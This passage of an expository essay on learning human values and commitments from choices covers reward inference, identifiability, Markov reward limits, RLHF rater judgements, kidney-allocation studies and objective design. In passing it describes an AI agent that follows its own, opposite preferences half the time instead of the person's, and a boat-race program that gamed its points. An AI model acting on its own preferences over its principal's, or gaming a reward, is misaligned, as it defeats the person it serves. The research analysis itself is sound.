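This is one third when β is 0, 24 percent when β is 0.25 and 2 percent when β is 1. Negative values of β, which would mean that the parent tends to choose worse options, give the same results as positive ones. The best estimate is therefore β = 0, so the algorithm infers that the parent chooses at random.

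After twenty equal splits in a row, the algorithm still predicts 5/5 with a probability of only one third. A parent who chose at random would produce such a record about once in 3.5 billion attempts. The developers should see from this that their model is wrong, but they won't notice if they only compare values of β.

If U depends only on who gets the session, changing the estimates of how much each child would gain cannot raise the probability of 5/5 above one third. The utility of 5/5 is always halfway between those of the other two options, as with the mother's coin toss.

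A system that accepted β = 0 and then maximised the total gain would treat the parent's commitment as noise and give Ann every ticket. Developers might instead fix β at some positive value and let the algorithm assign any score to each split. The algorithm would then give 5/5 the highest score, which the developers might misread as an estimate of the children's welfare.

### A price for equality or a fixed constraint

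The developers can fix the model by adding the gap in tickets as a feature:

U = total gain − λ × gap in tickets.

Here λ is the weight that Berry and colleagues called β. The three splits now have utilities of 12 − 10λ, 8 and 4 − 10λ, so 5/5 is still best if λ is more than 0.4.

The parent's choices show little more than that. The probability of an equal split is 99.75 percent both with λ = 1 and β = 1 and with λ = 0.5 and β = 6. If the developers fix β, every larger λ fits the record slightly better, so the estimate of λ grows without limit unless they penalise large weights. The estimate then depends on the size of the penalty, which the parent's choices do not determine.

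These values lead to very different decisions when more is at stake. If tutoring becomes ten times as valuable, the total gains are 120, 80 and 40, and 5/5 is best only if λ is more than 4.

| Value of tutoring | 5/5 is best if λ exceeds | Choice if λ = 1 | Choice if λ = 10 | Choice if equality is a fixed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the record | 0.4 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Ten times as high | 4 | 10/0 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
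| A hundred times as high | 40 | 10/0 | 10/0 | 5/5 |

A deliberate choice of 10/0 at some level would count against a fixed constraint, because it would show that this parent will give up equality for a large enough gain. But equal splits, however many there are, only raise the lower limit on λ, so they can never establish a fixed constraint.

Developers can learn more from a parent whose choices vary than from one who always chooses the same way. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows which reward functions remain possible after each kind of feedback. A preference for one option shows only that its value is at least as high as the other's, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of choosing it determines the difference in value. Suppose that β is 1 and that a parent offered only 5/5 and 10/0 chooses 5/5 in 88 percent of cases. The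 difference in utility is then about 2, so 10λ − 4 ≈ 2 and λ is about 0.6. If β is also unknown, the developers need the choice probability at different stakes as well.

A fixed constraint also conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose the parent could raise the total gain from 8 to 9 by accepting a risk that someone else will impose 10/0. Continuity requires the parent to accept the risk if it is small enough, but a parent who always puts equality first would refuse it, however small. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show that without continuity, the reward may have to be a list of numbers instead of a single number. For this parent, the first number would record equality, and the second would record the total gain, which would only break ties.

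### Values or mistakes

The developers have so far assumed that the parent chooses in a sensible if slightly erratic way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an algorithm can learn without assuming this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An explanation of the behaviour is any pair for which

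p(R) = the observed behaviour.

Every reward function can be paired with some planner to explain the observed behaviour. To prove this for any reward function R, we can choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and show that choosing the simplest doesn't help here. In the parent's case, the competing explanations include these.

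| What the parent wants | How the parent chooses |
|---|---|
| A high total, but not at the cost of equality | Picks the best option |
| Nothing at all | Picks 5/5 whatever the parent wants |
| To pick 5/5, for its own sake | Picks the option with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to pick 5/5 | Picks the option with the lowest immediate reward |

A very short program can turn any explanation into the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The explanations in the last three rows add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour and are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. For similar reasons, reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation gives an absurd one of about the same length.

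In the proof, the algorithm is given exactly what the person would do in every state, so more observations would not help. The proof also assumes a programming language in which operations such as "pick the highest" are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. One reason is that these explanations have to specify people's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

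The parent may be committed to equality or have an irrational attraction to even splits, and both explanations can fit everything the parent would ever do. To choose between them, developers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. One might be that people are not making a mistake if they keep to a choice after seeing what they give up by making it. This seems reasonable, and many of the Malawi parents would meet that condition, but the assumption is partly a judgement about rationality.

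Armstrong later argued in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that learning values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people interpret one another using similar assumptions, which an AI system could adopt. A commenter objected that these assumptions are as hard to identify as values. Armstrong replied that researchers can also look at how people reach their decisions, since two processes can produce the same behaviour but involve different preferences. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it does not rule out this approach. But the commenter doubted that neuroscientists could carry it out any time soon, and Armstrong conceded that he had been a bit glib about neuroscience.

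According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data in a separate step from learning the reward, and met significant practical difficulties.

### When the model of choice is wrong

Developers usually assume a simple model of choice and hope it is close enough. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong a model can be before the algorithm learns the wrong reward. They call a learned reward good enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

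An algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann rule meets the easier standard if people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if the probabilities don't follow the exponential formula. It meets the stricter standard only if people follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, although it may have the wrong β. If the algorithm assumes that people always choose optimally, no departure from that assumption is safe.

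Whether the parent meets the condition for the Boltzmann rule depends on what the reward is supposed to represent. If it is the parent's total evaluation, 5/5 is both the best and the most frequent action, so the algorithm will learn that 5/5 is best. (The parent never takes the other actions, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat them as merely improbable.) If the true reward is the children's total earnings, the parent's most frequent action is not the best one, and the algorithm will learn the wrong reward. More data will not correct this, because the theorems already assume unlimited data.

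Skalse and Abate also prove that an algorithm using any of the common models may learn a reward whose best policies are wrong if it is mistaken about how actions lead to outcomes, or about how much people discount the future. They prove, too, that a reward learned in one environment may give the wrong best policies in another where actions have different effects. This is a general version of the problem with raising the stakes, where the parent's choices at one value of tutoring did not show what the parent would choose at another.

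These theorems require the learned reward to be exactly equivalent to the true one, so they don't show how much a small error in the model would affect the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. In their longer paper of the same year, they cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which the errors in the reward shrank as the model of behaviour became more realistic. They also cite work by Haoyang Cao and colleagues, who showed that observing people in several environments leaves fewer possible rewards.

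### Commitments that no reward function expresses

Even developers who know exactly what a parent is committed to may be unable to express it as a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each type, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures.

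One example in the literature is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. A commitment to treat two children alike can have the same form. Suppose a parent gives Ann either a lesson or a book and then gives Ben one or the other, and the state records only whose turn it is. Two lessons or two books are acceptable, but one of each is not. The reward would have to make two lessons and two books each score higher than either mixture.

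- If Ann gets a lesson, a lesson for Ben must earn more than a book.
- If Ann gets a book, a book for Ben must earn more than a lesson.

But when Ben's turn comes, the state is the same in both cases, so the rewards for giving him a lesson or a book are the same too, and no pair of rewards can meet both conditions.

The developers could address this by including Ann's present in the state and rewarding the parent for giving Ben the same thing. Like redescribing the outcomes of the mother's coin toss, this works only if someone already knows which facts matter to the commitment. It may also require a lot of computation, since Abel and colleagues point out that the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

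Abel and colleagues assume a fixed description of the states, a finite environment, and deterministic policies. They provide an efficient procedure for finding a suitable reward when one exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the less often a suitable reward existed.

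Michael Bowling and colleagues later extended the analysis to environments that the agent cannot fully observe and to policies that depend on history. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reports that they showed a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth condition on timing. The mother who strictly prefers a coin toss violates one of the four axioms, independence, if the outcomes record only who gets the treat. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds exact conditions for three classes of tasks, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks, for which Abel and colleagues had given only counterexamples.

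### Choices compared with written instructions

People could also tell an AI system what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches in an online experiment with a final sample of 267 people.

1. Each person chose between two lotteries in 13 pairs.
2. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them.
3. Finally, they chose between 13 new pairs themselves.

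Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the participant's written instructions. Both copies then predicted the participant's 13 new choices. Participants had a reason to write good instructions because an AI agent's decision could determine their bonus.

| What the predictions used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
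| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard expected utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal violations of expected utility theory. The instructions Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves, which suggests that participants' preferences could be put into words but many people had trouble doing so. When one agent predicted better than the other, only 56 percent of participants had picked the better one to decide for them, which is not significantly more than chance.

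These results do not show whether AI agents can learn commitments, because the participants chose between amounts of money for themselves. Nobody else gained or lost, and nobody had made a promise, so most participants probably chose what they thought was best for them.

Counting correct predictions would not be a good test even if the choices had involved other people. An algorithm that predicts 5/5 every time is always right about the parent, whether it attributes the choices to a weight on equality, a constraint, or a false belief that equal splits do the most good. Telling these explanations apart requires new questions on which they predict different choices. Ellis and Huang made the new lotteries similar in structure to the old ones, although they raised the stakes tenfold in two pairs.

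Instructions may convey commitments better than they convey preferences over lotteries. If a parent truthfully says "I will not favour one child, no matter what is at stake", that rules out the possibility that they would do so for a large enough benefit, which would fit their choices equally well. But people may exaggerate their principles or misjudge what they would do at higher stakes.

When a person's instructions and choices conflict, which one an AI agent follows can depend on the model. Ellis and Huang gave agents both sources in cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time in its own set of conflicts.

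### Two utility functions in one record

In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (2026), Suleymanov looks for two sets of preferences in a single record of choices. He considers an AI agent that chooses on a person's behalf but may also have preferences of its own. It follows the person's with probability α and its own with probability 1 − α. Its probability of choosing x from a menu S is

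α × u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) × v(x)/v(S),

where u(x) and v(x) are positive numbers that represent the person's and the agent's preferences, and u(S) and v(S) are their sums over the menu. Each fraction is a Luce rule, which is the same as the Boltzmann rule if u(x) stands for exp(βU(x)).

Under a single Luce rule, removing an option from the menu never changes the relative probabilities of the remaining options. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A mixture of two different Luce rules generally violates it, and Suleymanov uses the violations to recover the mixture's components.

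In one of his examples, an AI agent chooses each of three options, x, y and z, a third of the time, so it seems to have no preferences. But when only x and y are available, it chooses x with probability 7/15 and y with probability 8/15. An analyst who also knows the person's own choice probabilities can work out that α is ½, that the person's weights for x, y and z are 1, ⅔ and ⅓, and that the agent's are 1, 2 and 3. The agent therefore follows the person's ranking half the time and its own, opposite ranking the other half.

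If the analyst sees both the person's choices and the agent's, they can determine α and both utility functions (up to their units), unless the agent chooses exactly as the person would. In that case, the agent could either share the person's preferences or be obedient. If the analyst sees only the agent's choices, there must be at least four options. The analyst can then almost always recover the two utility functions, but can't tell which is the person's and which is the agent's. This is because an agent that follows the person 75 percent of the time would make the same choices as one that follows the person 25 percent of the time, if the two utility functions were swapped.

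Suleymanov does not apply the model to conflicting motives in one person, but the mathematics would be the same. Suppose a parent acts half the time on the children's total gain, giving 10/0, 5/5 and 0/10 weights of 4, 2 and 1, and half the time on a commitment to equality, giving them weights of 1, 8 and 1. With all three splits available, the parent chooses 5/5 about 4.5 times as often as 0/10. Removing 10/0 lowers this ratio to 3.5. When acting on the total gain, the parent would usually have chosen 10/0, and now has to choose between the other two.

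The method could separate these motives only if the parent switches between them. A parent who weighs them together on every occasion, as in the formula with λ, follows a single Luce rule, so there are no violations to analyse. Suleymanov's model also does not fit the parent who always chooses 5/5, because it requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, and this parent never chooses the other two.

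Violations of independence can have other causes. Sen's guest, who takes an apple only if another is left, has a commitment that depends on the menu, so no fixed set of weights can represent it. Even if an analyst recovered two utility functions from a parent's choices, the choices would not show which one represented the commitment. Asking the parent which option would make the children better off, as Benjamin and colleagues asked people about their own happiness, might settle that. The answers could also replace the person's choices in Suleymanov's model, but only if the parent weighs the children's welfare the same way when answering as when choosing.

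## Moral judgements as training data

Developers of language models can ask people to make choices instead of waiting for them to do so. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads a request and two answers, and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to many such choices, often with the Bradley–Terry rule, and then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but use the same kind of comparisons.

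### What a rater's choice expresses

Suppose a user asks for comments on a poem, and a rater chooses between a blunt, useful answer and a kind, vague one. Her choice may depend on which question she has in mind.

| Question | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Which answer would I rather read? | The kind one |
| Which answer would do the user more good? | The blunt one |
| Which answer better fits the guideline "be encouraging"? | The kind one |

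If she picks the kind answer, the developers can't tell whether she was following her own taste or the guideline. Her taste is a preference in the everyday sense. The second question is about someone else's welfare, and she could answer the third without caring about the result.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters typically answer questions of the third kind. It calls their answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, such as how good a reply is as a helpful reply or as a harmless one. In an early project on robot control, raters judged how well a robot achieved its goal, and in OpenAI's work on GPT-3 they judged how well answers followed instructions. The OpenAI researchers said they had aligned GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this mislabels the data. In their view,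 the model is learning standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and the raters' choices are only evidence of what those standards require.

The wording of the questions supports them, since neither question asks what the rater likes. A rater who favours an answer in order to follow a guideline might never want such answers herself. A defender of the usual label could reply that she must still prefer, all things considered, to follow the guideline, but that is a preference for doing her job properly.

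A better objection is that guidelines don't settle every choice. If one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, or if both meet the standard equally well, the rater has to use her own priorities. Developers could find out how often this happens by giving the same raters the same pairs of answers under two different guidelines. A choice that changes with the guideline shows that the rater is following it, but an unchanged choice could reflect either her own taste or agreement between the two guidelines.

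The label matters when developers pool the choices of many raters. If 70 out of 100 raters enjoy an answer more, majority voting is a reasonable way to please people. If the question is whether the answer is harmful, the 70 may be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters who do not notice an antisemitic trope will let it through, and that a system trained on their judgements will repeat the mistake. They suggest sometimes giving more weight to the people most affected, who often know more about the harm. (More generally, they want AI systems to follow standards that people have agreed on for each system's role.)

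Many researchers call all this "preference". In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They also found researchers replacing human raters with synthetic data and language model judges. When a model compares two answers against a written standard, the result reflects a human preference only indirectly, if at all.

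### Choosing between two patients

Other researchers ask people directly for moral judgements. They describe two strangers who need a kidney and ask which of them should get the only one available. Respondents gain nothing either way, so self-interest cannot explain their choices as it might explain a purchase.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) was the first such study to feed people's answers into a kidney-matching algorithm. The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients should count. Eighty mentioned age, 53 behaviour that affects health, and 44 general health. The researchers turned these into three features with two values each: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible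 patients.

A Bradley–Terry model gave the young, healthy patient who rarely drank a score of 1, and an otherwise identical patient whose cancer was in remission a score of 0.24. The probability of choosing the first over the second is therefore 1/(1 + 0.24), or about 81 percent. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. The scores depend on how often people choose one patient over another, not on how much they think is at stake.

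Partly for this reason, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties between plans that gave the same number of people a kidney. In their simulations, patients with the highest score received a kidney nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made almost no difference.

Freedman and colleagues required every participant to choose a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while the other group of 62 could answer "flip a coin" instead. The "favourite" in the table is the patient who got more votes.

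| | Favourite | Other patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Coin flip not allowed | 83% | 17% | – |

If people asked for a coin flip only when they were indifferent, they should have split evenly when forced to choose, and the favourite would have received 62 + 15 = 77 percent of the votes. It actually received 83 percent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the people who would have flipped a coin chose the favourite when they had to decide. They resemble the parents in Malawi who gave one child five scholarship tickets and the other four. They leaned towards one patient but may have wanted both to have a chance, or may not have wanted to be responsible for the decision.

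Training a language model on such choices does not easily teach it when to hesitate. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found that older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever chose to flip a coin instead of picking a patient. They then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Training raised the best model's accuracy in predicting people's later answers from 45 to 66 percent. The trained models did flip coins, but over 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the flips that people made. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models did not know whose answer they were predicting, and two people can treat the same case differently.

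### The same case on another day

The same person can also judge the same case differently at different times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between patients in 60 cases per session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the cases appeared in every session. In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, participants chose the patient they usually chose more than 99 percent of the time in the three easy cases, and 86 to 88 percent of the time in the three controversial ones. Only five people never changed an answer to any of the six repeated cases.

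Participants' scores averaged 86 percent and were spread out between those expected from random choice and complete consistency. Someone who chose at random each of the 20 times a case appeared would still score about 59 percent, because random choices usually favour one patient slightly. The average would also be 86 percent if a third of the participants had chosen at random and the rest had always chosen the same patient in each case.

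The measure also does not depend on the order of the answers. A woman who chooses patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five has probably changed her mind, but she scores 50 percent, the same as a woman who alternates between them.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of all possible cases, compared with 73 percent for models of different people. Models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule perfectly agreed only 89 percent of the time. Perhaps half of the apparent change in people's judgements between sessions therefore came from fitting each model to just 60 answers.

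*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar rates in a larger sample of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They changed their answers between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. Models of individual participants made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable group.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that this is more than random noise, partly because people changed their answers most in cases that were hard for them. That doesn't follow, because the Bradley–Terry rule predicts the same pattern for someone whose values never change. Someone who answers erratically also gets smaller estimated weights, which makes every case look close. (Boerstler and colleagues had reduced this problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size.)

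Models of the same person agreed less when more time had passed between sessions. This is better evidence of real change, though the correlation was weak. The more stable participants also came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they cared about most. Developers would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone cannot show which it is.

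### Rules that a weighted sum misses

Most of these models score each patient by adding up weighted features. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about whom they would choose and why, to see whether people think this way. Ten used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature as more than a quantity to be weighted. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, when they believed the risk of death rose.

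Suppose a man thinks that having any dependants is worth five extra years of life, and that further dependants add nothing. A weighted sum cannot represent this threshold.

- He chooses a patient with one dependant and 10 years to gain over one with no dependants and 14 years. A dependant must then be worth more than four years.
- He chooses a patient with one dependant and 11 years to gain over one with two dependants and 10 years. A dependant must then be worth less than one year.

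No single weight fits both choices. Another interviewee looked first at years of life, and considered dependants only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than three years, and take three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 0 |

The rule picks A over B and B over C, because the years are close and the first patient in each pair has more dependants. But it picks C over A, because four years is not close. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function can fit them, whatever features it includes.

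Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that first apply a learned rule to each feature, such as "any dependants or none", and then combine the results. These models predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier ones. They can represent the first man's threshold. But if they combine the results with the Bradley–Terry rule, each patient still gets a single score, so the models cannot reproduce the circle.

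Almost all the interviewees also ruled out race, gender and religion without being asked, and most did not want to consider how many hours a patient would be able to work. Some who thought a feature was relevant still worried that using it would be unfair, and a few interviewees suggested using such features only to break ties. Keswani and colleagues note that fairness may be a constraint for some people and one consideration among several for others.

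### Noise, dilemmas and missing commitments

When a person gives different answers to the same case, there are several possible explanations, and each calls for different data.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Slips of attention | People change their answers in easy cases too, and call one answer a mistake when they see both |
| Indifference | People accept a coin flip, but one extra year of life for either patient settles the matter |
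| A dilemma with no best answer | People accept a coin flip, and still want one after the extra year |
| A change of mind | The answer switches once and stays switched |
| A commitment that the features omit | The answers look erratic one at a time, but become predictable once researchers add the missing fact |

Slips probably explain little of the variation in people's answers. Their answers were almost perfectly stable in the easy cases, and when Boerstler and colleagues asked them to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which one would not expect if they were being careless.

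Indifference is harder to separate from a dilemma, because the studies with repeated sessions made people choose a patient every time. One interviewee picked a patient with a dependant over one who would live ten years longer, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision", which does not sound like indifference. Repeating the cases with a coin flip allowed, and then slightly improving one patient's prospects, would show how common such dilemmas are.

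A commitment left out of the model could look like noise if it concerns the whole series of decisions. Suppose a woman thinks that childless patients should not lose every time. After giving one kidney to a parent, she gives the next to someone without children, though she chose the parent in the same case last week. Researchers who kept the order of the cases could test for this by adding her previous decisions to the model.

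Many commitments would cause no instability. Someone committed to never counting criminal records gets a weight of zero for that feature, and so does someone who thinks the records are medically irrelevant. The interviewees gave both reasons. To tell the two apart, researchers could tell people that patients with a criminal record are more likely to lose the new kidney, and see who starts to count the record.

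## Ways to represent commitments in an AI system's objective

Suppose developers have established, by careful questioning, that a parent is committed to treating two children, Ann and Ben, equally. They still have to decide what an AI assistant should do about this commitment when the parent asks it to book ten piano lessons. Each lesson Ann takes adds 3 units to her welfare, and each lesson Ben takes adds 1 unit to his. If *a* is the number of lessons for Ann and *b* is the number for Ben, the assistant could handle the commitment in any of four ways.

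1. It maximises the children's estimated welfare, 3a + b.
2. It maximises the parent's total evaluation, which includes a cost for unequal numbers: 3a + b − 3|a − b|.
3. It treats equality as a constraint and maximises 3a + b only among splits with a = b.
4. It asks the parent for reasons and acts on the answer.

| Situation | Maximise welfare | Maximise total evaluation | Equality as a constraint | Ask first |
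|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10/0 | 5/5 | 5/5 | Books 5/5 once the parent explains the principle |
| Lessons do ten times as much good | 10/0 | 10/0 | 5/5 | Asks whether the principle still holds |
| Ann gets four lessons at school, which the parent doesn't know | 10/0 | 5/5 | 5/5 | Tells the parent and asks whether those lessons count |
| Ben would resent getting fewer lessons than Ann, and lose 12 units | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | Tells the parent, who now has two reasons for 5/5 |
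| Ben hates the piano and loses 1 unit per lesson | 10/0 | 5/5 | 5/5 | Asks whether something else for Ben would be fair |

An assistant that maximises welfare gives the commitment no weight of its own. It books equal lessons only when Ben's resentment of an unequal split would reduce welfare by more than the split would otherwise increase it.

When the stakes rise, an assistant that maximises total evaluation gives up equality. The parent might agree with that or be appalled, and we cannot tell which from equal purchases at the original stakes. The equality constraint avoids this problem but can be too rigid. If the lessons were speech therapy and only Ann had a stammer, few parents would insist on five for each child.

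The parent can also be wrong about the facts. If neither child had lessons at school in earlier years, equal purchases always produced equal totals, so the record does not show which the parent wanted. If the parent wanted equal totals, the assistant should now book three lessons for Ann and seven for Ben.

Ben's dislike of the piano shows another weakness of a fixed formula. Two of the assistants keep booking lessons that make him worse off, though the parent might be just as happy to spend the money on Ben's football.

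Asking takes the parent's time, so the assistant could work out the best split under several interpretations of the commitment and ask only when the splits differ. But someone has to supply those interpretations, because an assistant without the equal-spending interpretation would not ask about football.

### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six things that an AI system could be designed to follow.

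| Target | What the system does | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally says | It can miss the point, like a program that circled endlessly to collect points in a boat race it was supposed to finish |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can intend something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and it says little about emergencies |
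| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Such a person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | It may wrong somebody else |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Somebody has to choose the values |

These targets lead to different bookings. The parent's revealed preference is five lessons for each child, but eight for Ann may be more in the parent's own interest, because the parent loves to hear her play. The first of the four assistants serves the children's interests instead. Gabriel's definition covers one person and one system, so it does not specify whose interests should count in a family.

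Gabriel sees a good deal in favour of basing an AI system's objective on people's interests. People disagree less about what makes a life go well than about which aims are rational, and a system that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves. But stealing may be in my interest even though I am not entitled to steal. Likewise, it may be in a parent's interest to break a promise to treat their children equally.

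Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI systems with principles, which can leave people free to direct a system within limits. One example is John Stuart Mill's principle that people may act as they wish unless they harm others. It would let the parent insist on equal lessons, but might stop the assistant from booking lessons that made Ben miserable. People disagree about principles too, so Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing them, not to discover the true moral theory.

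### Weights, constraints and separate values

Gabriel doubts that developers can build a capable system first and choose its values later, because reinforcement learning maximises a number, which suits utilitarianism better than it suits rights or duties. Training a system to maximise reward within constraints is promising, but developers must specify the constraints completely in advance, and trained systems tend to satisfy them only approximately.

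Even "equal lessons" is hard to specify. If the parent can afford nine lessons, a strict constraint leads the assistant to book four each for Ann and Ben and leave the ninth unbooked, for a total of 16 units of welfare. If the constraint allows a difference of one, as most parents in the Malawi scholarship lottery did with their tickets, the assistant books five for Ann and four for Ben, for a total of 19.

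Constrained learning algorithms often limit only an average, so they can allow individual outcomes that violate the commitment. Suppose the rule is that the expected difference between Ann's and Ben's lessons must be zero. A coin toss between 10/0 and 0/10 satisfies this rule, and its expected total is 20 units, the same as for 5/5. The assistant then has no reason to prefer the equal split, though a parent who wants equal inputs would object to one child getting ten lessons and the other none.

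Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people in a way that allows for both weights and constraints. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by each value separately, here Ann's progress, Ben's progress and equality, then combines these evaluations as far as possible, and finally decides. Combining them might produce a weighted sum, a constraint, or a ranking in which one value always comes first. It might also leave some options unranked. An assistant that modelled the parent this way could represent equality separately from the children's progress, which a single learned score does not. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about the separate values, and propose also using what language models have learned about the meaning of words such as "helpful".

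### Interviews and moral graphs

An assistant that asks for reasons needs a way to record the answers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises two common methods. A ranking of options leaves out why the person holds it, while a plain sentence such as "be helpful" does not settle what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without dictating which values people should hold.

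To represent commitments in an AI system's objective, developers could limit what values may be about, or require each value to come from a real situation or practice. They could also check that a value does something useful, such as helping people cooperate, or record when people see one value as an improvement on another.

Edelman and colleagues' main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed.

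1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. It keeps the criteria that matter to them in themselves and drops those that are only a means to something else.
3. People judge whether someone would become wiser by following one of these values rather than another in that situation.
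4. The judgements form a graph of comparisons between values, and an algorithm uses it to find the values that the group regards as wisest.

Some people began with answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they paid attention to whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

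The second step suits the parent's case well. It would keep equal treatment if the parent cares about it for its own sake and drop it if the parent only wants to prevent quarrels, a difference that purchases cannot show.

But the format fits some commitments badly. Paying attention to whether each child gets a fair share is different from refusing to favour one of them, and looking for mentors is different from obeying a religious prohibition. An interview that turns rules into things to notice may lose the part of a rule that matters most when the stakes rise. The 89 percent figure also shows only that people accepted the procedure, not that it described their values accurately. Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical".

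Asking can also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. An assistant that asked "Would you hold Ann back?" might get a different answer from one that asked "Would you favour Ann?" A parent who has no ready explanation may accept whatever reason the assistant suggests.

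### Hard choices

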